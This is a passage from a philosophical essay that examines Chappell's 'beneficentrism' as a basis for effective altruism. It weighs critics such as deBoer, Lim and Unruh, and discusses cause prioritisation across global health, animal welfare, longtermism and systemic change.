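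The results for organ donors support Chappell's proposal, because they show that people can hold the altruistic part of utilitarianism without the part that permits harm, and make considerable sacrifices to act on it. The results for effective altruists fit it less well, because on average they seem to accept some of the controversial parts too. They are more willing than others to agree with statements that endorse harming innocent people, though this doesn't mean that most of them approve of it. Their high scores on impartial beneficence are also less informative than they look, since the study defined effective altruists by their commitment to impartiality and impact. Nor does the scale test for beneficentrism, because its statement about sacrificing a leg concerns what morality requires, and a beneficentrist who gives away a fifth of her income could consistently refuse to make that sacrifice.

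The same study found that people who put more weight on loyalty to family tended to be less inclined towards impartial and effective altruism, in all three groups. Chappell maintains that a devoted parent can be a beneficentrist, and logically he is right. In practice the combination may be less common than he would like. (Loyalty to one's group, surprisingly, went with more of this kind of altruism.)

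### What would justify the project

Chappell's claim is most convincing as an account of why effective altruism is worth doing. Utilitarianism would justify it only to utilitarians. Beneficentrism assumes less, so it is more likely to be true, and it still supports giving a good share of one's income to the charities that help most. In the interview, Chappell describes constraints and prerogatives as "epicycles" that make little practical difference compared with how much one attends to impartial beneficence. Yglesias's endorsement suggests that the view also appeals to people outside philosophy.

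A utilitarian and a deontologist may disagree about whether it would be right to kill one person to save five, but they don't need to settle that question to explain why they both give a tenth of their income to malaria charities. Both can say that children's lives matter a great deal and that bed nets save some of them cheaply. Berkey compares such agreement to John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which citizens with different moral outlooks support the same principles of justice. But he thinks effective altruists, unlike Rawls's citizens, have a reason to keep arguing about their deeper differences, because their common goal is to improve the world and they might be wrong about what counts as an improvement.

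The shared reason also has to explain why one should choose the most effective way of helping. In 2016 the head of Oxfam GB said that working only where schooling is cheap would abandon children in places like South Sudan. Chappell replies that a charity that can't help everyone will leave some children without help whatever it does. If it educates 100 children in South Sudan when it could have educated 1,000 in Bangladesh, 900 more children go without schooling. One needn't be a utilitarian to find this persuasive, but one must accept some aggregation. Chappell grants that critics might develop an objection based on fairness, for instance that everyone should get some chance of being helped. A beneficentrist could give some weight to fairness and still think that the schooling of 900 children is a lot to give up for it.

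### Does everyone already agree?

If beneficentrism is so widely acceptable, it may be too obvious to be the core of effective altruism. DeBoer, in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, calls the movement's aims "utterly banal" and thinks everyone who sincerely tries to act charitably already shares them. He argues that nothing commendable in the movement is distinctive to it. He would keep its work on malaria prevention and clean drinking water but discard its philosophy.

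Chappell replies that hardly anyone has a cause-agnostic concern for the general good, meaning a willingness to support whichever cause does the most good. Most people say they want to do good effectively, but then give to a local children's hospital or a puppy shelter without asking whether the money would do more elsewhere. (He doesn't claim to be a model, and admits that vegans care more about animals than he does.) *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* supports him on one point, that everyday helping tends to favour people who are close, familiar and similar.

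DeBoer is right, though, that nearly everybody who does good wants to do it effectively, in the sense that the manager of a puppy shelter presumably wants to run it well. But she probably doesn't ask whether her donors should be helping chickens instead. In *Effective altruism and the human mind*, Schubert and Caviola note that people sacrifice a lot for others but don't do so effectively, which neither a cynical nor an idealistic theory of human nature explains very well. The philosopher Dillon Bowen argues that most people would prefer on reflection to give effectively, but cognitive biases get in the way. If he is right, the goal is as common as deBoer says, but a movement would still have plenty to do.

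Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* makes this reply in more detail. In it, Scott Alexander suggests that effective altruists set aside a fixed share of their income for charity or take a charitable job, think hard about which causes matter most, and then actually do these things. He guesses that less than a tenth of people do the first and less than a tenth of those do the second, which would leave fewer than one in a hundred. His account of himself is more persuasive than these guesses. He says he probably wouldn't give much if he hadn't pledged 10 percent of his income, because there is always something else he needs the money for. He compares the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, since many alcoholics want to quit but only some join.

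A principle can be banal and still be worth organizing around, but Chappell's reply makes this one less banal by making it more demanding. A woman could devote much of her life to helping the world's poorest people and refuse to consider that shrimp might matter more. Chappell would say that her goal is fine but narrower than concern for the impartial good. Yet she looks like a beneficentrist by most ordinary standards, and certainly like a decent person. The more he stresses how strange the effective altruist's outlook is, the harder it is to claim that every decent person must share it.

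### The missing rivals

Chappell had earlier offered a different kind of evidence that few people act on beneficentrism. In *The Strange Shortage of Moral Optimizers* (2022), he asks why critics who say they share effective altruism's values, but think the movement hopelessly misguided, haven't started a better one. He imagines a rival might focus on local political organizing, or appeal to solidarity instead of cosmopolitan ideals. He would welcome such a movement if it reasoned well and didn't do harm. He suspects none exists because many critics don't really hold these values, or don't take them seriously enough to act.

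Commenters on the forum suggested several candidates. One named animal advocates who had chosen factory farming because it was the largest source of harm, and people working on AI safety. Both groups predated effective altruism and later joined it. Another proposed Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group whose members he had found less complacent than effective altruists, though he granted that it doesn't focus on the general good as such. A third suggested religions, because many ask their members to give away part of their income and faith-based organizations help distribute the Against Malaria Foundation's nets. Chappell agreed that some religious communities might qualify, but he thought the major religions had too much parochialism and hostility to outsiders to be called beneficentrist as a whole.

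None of these is a clear case of a separate movement that looks for the best way to help anyone, whatever the cause. But insincerity isn't the only possible explanation for the shortage. One commenter observed that effective altruism tends to absorb its better critics, and the examples of animal advocates and AI safety researchers show that this can happen to whole movements. Another pointed out that effective altruism had far more money than its neighbours and could outbid them for talent. He added that many people give carefully without joining anything, and that someone who thinks effective altruism is a cult has little reason to found a similar group. Chappell has probably shown that organized beneficence of this kind is rare, but not that its critics are insincere.

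### A safe claim for a radical one

DeBoer calls effective altruism's aims banal, but in the same essay he also calls it a "Trojan horse for utilitarianism". The two complaints fit together if effective altruists present the banal claim in public and rely on the radical one in private. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a radical claim (the bailey), retreats to a safe one (the motte) when challenged, and returns to the radical claim when the critics have gone.

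Chappell proposes testing the charge by asking whether the person would be satisfied if others accepted the motte, and whether he needs the bailey to support what he recommends.

Chappell says he would be satisfied if more people accepted beneficentrism and acted on it. But he is broadly utilitarian himself, and he has encouraged like-minded philosophers to build support for utilitarianism in universities, partly because academic opinion tends to spread to the rest of society. For the general public, he has recommended promoting beneficentrism or effective altruism instead. He explained that most people aren't interested in moral theory, and that nobody really wants to encourage them to push strangers in front of trolleys. A suspicious reader could see this as a plan to persuade academics of utilitarianism first and the public later.

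It would be an odd trick, however, since Chappell published the plan under his own name and openly defends utilitarianism whenever it is the topic. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, he also argues that people should be very sceptical of the idea that lying about morality would be for the best. Anyone who lives by beneficentrism without becoming a utilitarian gives him nearly everything he wants. He therefore passes the first test as an advocate of effective altruism, but not quite as a moral theorist, because he would also like to persuade people that utilitarianism is right.

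The movement's most familiar recommendations, such as pledging 10 percent of one's income to effective charities, don't depend on utilitarianism either. But Chappell's answer about utilitarianism doesn't address deBoer's other complaint, that effective altruists start with the simple idea of doing good well and end up debating whether termites are sentient. Some of their causes do depend on further assumptions. Berkey notes, for example, that people who give priority to preventing human extinction usually assume that it is better for more people with good lives to exist. The core commitments he identifies neither include nor exclude that view.

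Someone who recommends such a cause and, when challenged, replies only that surely it's good to help others effectively is using a motte-and-bailey, even if she has never been a utilitarian. She would have to defend the further assumptions behind her recommendation. The forum writer who wanted to add beneficentrism to MacAskill's definition warned members against using this motte-and-bailey to defend particular charities and careers.

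## What it implies for choosing causes

People who make helping others a central project may still disagree about whether to pay for mosquito nets, campaign on behalf of caged hens or try to prevent human extinction. Chappell thinks differences in moral theory will seldom explain these disagreements. The textbook he edits supports this with a survey of the main departures from utilitarianism and what each would change in practice.

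Moral constraints have little effect on which causes to choose, because the most effective ways of helping people don't violate anyone's rights. Someone who values equality for its own sake, or who gives priority to the worse off, will mostly want to help the same people as a utilitarian, since an extra dollar makes far more difference to a homeless person than to a billionaire. Desert also makes little difference. Many people think wrongdoers have a weaker claim to help, but donors can do the most for the global poor, factory-farmed animals and future generations, almost none of whom have done anything to weaken their claim.

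Whether partiality favours a local donation depends on how much more good the money would do elsewhere. Suppose a donation does 100 times as much good abroad as in the donor's own town. If she gives her neighbours' well-being ten times the weight of a stranger's, the distant donation still counts for ten times as much as the local one. The local donation would come out ahead only if she weighted her neighbours more than 100 times as heavily. According to the textbook, the real difference is hundreds of times in many cases, though partialists don't agree on how much extra weight is justified. Many parents would put their own child's life above the lives of a hundred strangers, but hardly anyone would do the same for a neighbour.

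The same sums show why choosing well can matter more than giving more. If a woman who earns $60,000 gives 1 percent of it to a charity 100 times as effective as a typical one, she does ten times as much good as she would by giving 10 percent to the typical charity. The smaller gift does more good whenever the better charity is more than ten times as effective.

The argument is weaker when the options are closer in cost-effectiveness. In Chappell's Oxfam example, the same money educates only ten times as many children in Bangladesh as in South Sudan. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would choose South Sudan if she thought schooling a child there mattered more than ten times as much. That weight seems too high, but a weight of three might not be, and it would favor South Sudan if the same money educated only twice as many children in Bangladesh.

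Chappell rejects a different reason for choosing South Sudan, that no group should go without help. He thinks individuals matter, not groups, so Oxfam's earlier help to other Bangladeshis does nothing for a Bangladeshi child who gets no schooling. But he allows that a small core of educated citizens might greatly improve a country's prospects. In that case the 100 places in South Sudan could do more good than the 1,000 in Bangladesh, and a utilitarian would also choose them.

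### When the numbers don't count

People who reject aggregation are the large exception, and they could reasonably toss a coin between the two countries. Those who accept aggregation only among claims of similar strength would agree with Chappell about the schools, because each child would gain roughly the same thing. The textbook points out that many real decisions set large interests of a few people against small interests of many.

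This limits how much agreement Chappell can expect. The textbook's conclusion covers almost any reasonable view *that endorses aggregation*, whereas he says that every decent view includes beneficentrism. To support his claim with the textbook's conclusion, he would have to show that rejecting aggregation is indecent as well as mistaken. That is hard to believe of someone who tosses a coin between saving one stranger and saving five because she thinks each of them deserves an equal chance. She is probably wrong about what taking people seriously requires, but she does take all six seriously.

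### Guide dogs

Effective altruists welcome people with many different values, and they also tell donors they have picked the wrong charity. The philosopher Chong-Ming Lim, in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, argues that they can't consistently do both. In his main example, which uses figures from 2015, training a guide dog for one blind person costs $40,000 to $50,000, while preventing someone in a poor country from developing trachoma, a disease that causes blindness, costs $20 to $100. Effective altruists conclude that people who pay for guide dogs are misguided.

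Lim replies that these donors may want a fair and inclusive society, in which disability doesn't shut people out. This is a different aim from preventing as much blindness as possible. Effective altruists can still point out that trachoma charities do more for well-being, but the donors can agree and go on paying for guide dogs.

This is a good objection to anyone who claims to be neutral about values, but Chappell takes the goal of effective altruism to be promoting well-being. He contrasts it with imaginary movements for "Effective Justice" or "Effective Aesthetics". A beneficentrist can value inclusion, but she must also think well-being matters a great deal. At $100 a case, the money for the cheapest guide dog would spare 400 people from trachoma. If she still prefers to fund the dog, she seems to be letting another value far outweigh well-being.

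Lim's donor could, however, give a tenth of her income to trachoma charities and buy the guide dog with some of the rest. Beneficentrism allows her other projects, so it gives no more reason to criticize her for buying the guide dog than for taking a holiday.

### What each cause needs

Beneficentrism by itself does not rank the main causes that effective altruists support. Each of them depends on further premises:

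- Global health: donors need reliable estimates of what their money achieves. In 2023 Chappell put the average cost of saving a child's life at about $5,000, for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell rates most highly.
- Animal welfare: donors need a view about which animals can suffer, and how much their suffering matters compared with a human being's.
- Existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, such as some pandemics or AI: donors need to know how likely a catastrophe is and how far money can reduce the danger. They also need a view about very small probabilities, and about whether it is good for more people to exist.

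The premise about animals can by itself reverse a ranking of causes. Suppose, for illustration, that $5,000 could either save one child's life or spare a million shrimp a painful death. If sparing each shrimp matters more than a millionth as much as saving the child, sparing the shrimp takes priority. Two people equally devoted to the general welfare could still differ by a factor of a thousand in how much weight they give a shrimp's death.

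For existential risk, the estimates can matter even more. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) describe a pessimist who expects 100 trillion future people. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 percent, and thinks $1 billion of careful spending would cut that chance by 0.001 percent of itself. If one multiplies the lives at stake by the probability of saving them, his figures imply a cost of $100,000 per life, much more than it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination unreasonable and suggest that $1 billion has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. With the same future population, the cost falls to $1 per life.

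Both estimates are compatible with beneficentrism, and the choice between them depends mostly on questions about AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

Chappell has two tests for whether someone has a cause-agnostic concern for the general good. They must be open to the possibility that shrimp welfare matters more than saving a human life, and open to preferring a 10 percent chance of saving a million people over saving 1,000 for certain. The gamble saves 100,000 people on average, but has a 90 percent chance of saving nobody. Because the tests require only openness, people who pass both can still rank the causes in any order.

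Someone who takes the 10 percent gamble may still refuse one with much longer odds. On Greaves and MacAskill's figure, a $10,000 donation has about a one in ten billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe. A cautious donor might square every probability before multiplying it by the lives at stake. She would treat the 10 percent chance as 1 percent, so the gamble would still be worth 10,000 lives to her and she would take it. But by the same rule, her $10,000 would be worth a millionth of a life if spent on AI safety and about two lives if spent on nets. Chappell allows a modest degree of risk aversion. Her rule may go beyond that, but he gives no precise limit.

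Greaves and MacAskill consider this kind of worry one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. Their main answer is that on a theory that avoids such gambles, a tiny drop in probability must at some point outweigh any increase in the prize, however large, which is also strange. They also point out that the odds look less absurd for society as a whole than for one donor. People wear helmets to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and Greaves and MacAskill think society can affect the far future with much better odds than that.

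Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true can give effectively without settling the dispute between utilitarians and deontologists. But she does need a view about how much shrimp and future people matter and whether to bet on long odds, and utilitarians disagree with each other about some of these questions. If she multiplies the stakes under each view by her confidence in it, the view with the highest stakes will tend to determine her choice even if she thinks it is probably false.

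She could divide her money instead. In a forum comment, Chappell describes sorting causes into philosophical "buckets" and says he would add another only if a deeper principle were at stake. He might do so, for example, if relieving human suffering and relieving animal suffering turned out to be meaningfully different. Within each bucket, he mostly defers to people he trusts who have looked into the details. If she divides her money, it won't all depend on one premise that could be false, but she still has to decide how much goes in each bucket.

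### People who may never exist

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Chappell argues that distance in time matters no more than distance in space, so people living a thousand years from now count as much as people on another continent. Preventing extinction raises a further problem, because it mostly allows people to exist who otherwise wouldn't, and some philosophers deny that this is good.

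Chappell defends the moderate position that there are strong reasons to care about people who already exist and weaker reasons to bring more good lives into existence. When enough lives are at stake, the weaker reasons can add up to a lot. Suppose an existing person counts for 1,000 times as much as a possible future one. At $1 per future life, AI safety work would cost the equivalent of $1,000 per existing life, which is still less than the nets cost. The weight would have to exceed 5,000 for the nets to be the better choice. At the pessimist's $100,000 per life, the nets are better even without any extra weight for existing people.

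Even someone who gives no weight to additional lives needn't dismiss the cause. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing everyone's death saves 80,000 lives on average. If that chance costs $1 billion, each life saved costs $12,500. The nets save only two and a half times as many lives for the same money. Chappell adds that many people who are neutral about extra happy lives think extra miserable ones are bad, which gives them a reason to prevent futures that contain immense suffering.

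He also thinks neutrality is implausible in itself, because it implies that a future utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for people alive today could make up for human extinction. Combined with the view that miserable lives are bad, it seems to imply that voluntary extinction would be the best possible outcome.

Chappell's view faces a well-known objection. If additional lives are good, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living might be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Chappell replies that the same puzzle arises within a single life, where a very long stretch of barely good moments might be better than a shorter but wonderful one, so denying the value of new lives doesn't avoid the puzzle.

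The comparison isn't perfect, because nobody loses out when a life never begins, as someone does when a life is cut short. Chappell answers this objection in *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*. People can decide not to create a miserable life for the sake of the person who would have lived it, even though that person will then never exist. So, he argues, they can also create a happy life for someone's sake.

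Stefan Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, gives a different reason for caring less about people in the far future. He argues that caring about them as much as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism. But he also thinks people should plausibly do much more for the far future than they do now, and a beneficentrist could accept all of this.

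### Is there a duty to choose the best?

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people *ought* to act on these stakes. Under their Stakes-Sensitivity Principle, "one ought to choose a near-best option" when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraint stands in the way, and any personal prerogatives are comparatively minor. They believe the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions. The principle allows absolute constraints, so a person can accept it and still think torture is always wrong.

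Unruh rejects the principle in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). She thinks the duty of beneficence is inherently limited. People should help others often enough, but they have latitude in how they do it, even when the best option would not require much sacrifice. She also considers the weaker claim that helping the far future is better but not required. She replies that if sacrifices for present people and for future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the higher stakes make.

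Chappell defends the principle under the name beneficentrism. He thinks latitude makes sense as protection against burdensome demands, but not when helping is no burden, as with the lifeguard button. He also says that "ought" can refer to what a good person would choose after weighing all the reasons, not only to a duty, and that good people want to do more than the minimum.

That answers Unruh's question about the stakes, since one optional act can be much better than another. But giving this answer means conceding much of her case, which was against a duty. Unruh and beneficentrists may still disagree about reasons. In one passage, Unruh suggests that the strength of a reason to help depends on a person's commitments and relationships "in addition to or instead of" the number of interests at stake. A beneficentrist can accept that commitments and relationships matter as well as the number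 of interests, but not that they replace it.

The principle also goes further than beneficentrism. Consider a doctor who gives 15 percent of her income to malaria charities, although she believes that AI safety work would do a thousand times as much good. Helping others is one of her central projects, so she satisfies the 2022 definition, but she isn't choosing a near-best option. The claim that she ought to switch, even in Chappell's milder sense of "ought", requires the further premise that a given donation should go where it does the most good. Chappell believes this, but he didn't include it in the definition, so the name doesn't really fit. If "ought" does mean duty, the principle goes even further beyond the definition.

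A commenter on Chappell's post raised another objection, crediting it to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Benefits to different people might add up fully in judging how good an outcome is, but not in judging how strong a reason there is to bring it about. There could then be only a fairly weak reason to do something with superb consequences. Chappell found it puzzling that someone ought to do something while hoping that she fails to do it. The commenter agreed that this would be strange, but wanted to think about it more. If Mogensen is right, the limits of aggregation matter most for existential risk, where the case for action depends on adding up the largest numbers.

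### Systemic change

Other critics think effective altruists overlook the most important work because they can't measure it. Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen argue that effective altruists' methods can't address long-standing structural injustices, because these can't be quantified. They add that effective altruists undermine their own efforts by supporting some of the social structures that cause suffering. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan asks how anyone could calculate the expected value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. The calculation would have to include the value of an unrecognizably different world, and perhaps of people becoming different sorts of people.

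Chappell replies that if a critic's total evidence suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than safer alternatives, effective altruists should work for it too. If the evidence doesn't suggest this, the critic has no basis for thinking it the better option. He doesn't insist on controlled trials, and says that someone could cite the record of civil rights activism, for example. On supporting harmful structures, he points out that even the best structures, such as democracy, cause some suffering, and that replacing a flawed one may require too much sacrifice or be too risky.

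This is a good reply to anyone who claims that systemic change would do more good but refuses to compare it with anything else. It also refutes the charge that effective altruists can fund only what they can measure precisely, since they fund efforts to prevent extinction.

It doesn't fully answer the worry about estimates. Chappell says the critic has no basis for thinking that revolution is a better bet than mosquito nets, but the evidence might also be too thin to show that it's a worse one. Chappell responds that it would be indefensible to pass up saving someone's life for a gamble that isn't even clearly positive. That is persuasive, but it relies on preferring the safer option when the odds are unclear, which many longtermists can't easily do.

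The comparison with extinction therefore helps the critics as well. Chappell says that if effective altruists can estimate the harm of extinction, somebody needs to explain why they can't estimate the harm of racism. A sceptic could answer that they can't estimate either. Greaves and MacAskill take this possibility seriously. They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, because the benefits of science would not have occurred to them. They still think rough estimates are reasonable today, but they admit their figures are contentious.

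Srinivasan's point about becoming different sorts of people is harder to answer with a rough estimate. If a revolution changed what people wanted from life, a forecast made today might misjudge how good their lives would be. A beneficentrist can reply that some things, such as hunger and losing a child, would almost certainly still be bad for them. This lets her compare some of the effects, though probably not the ones a revolutionary cares about most.
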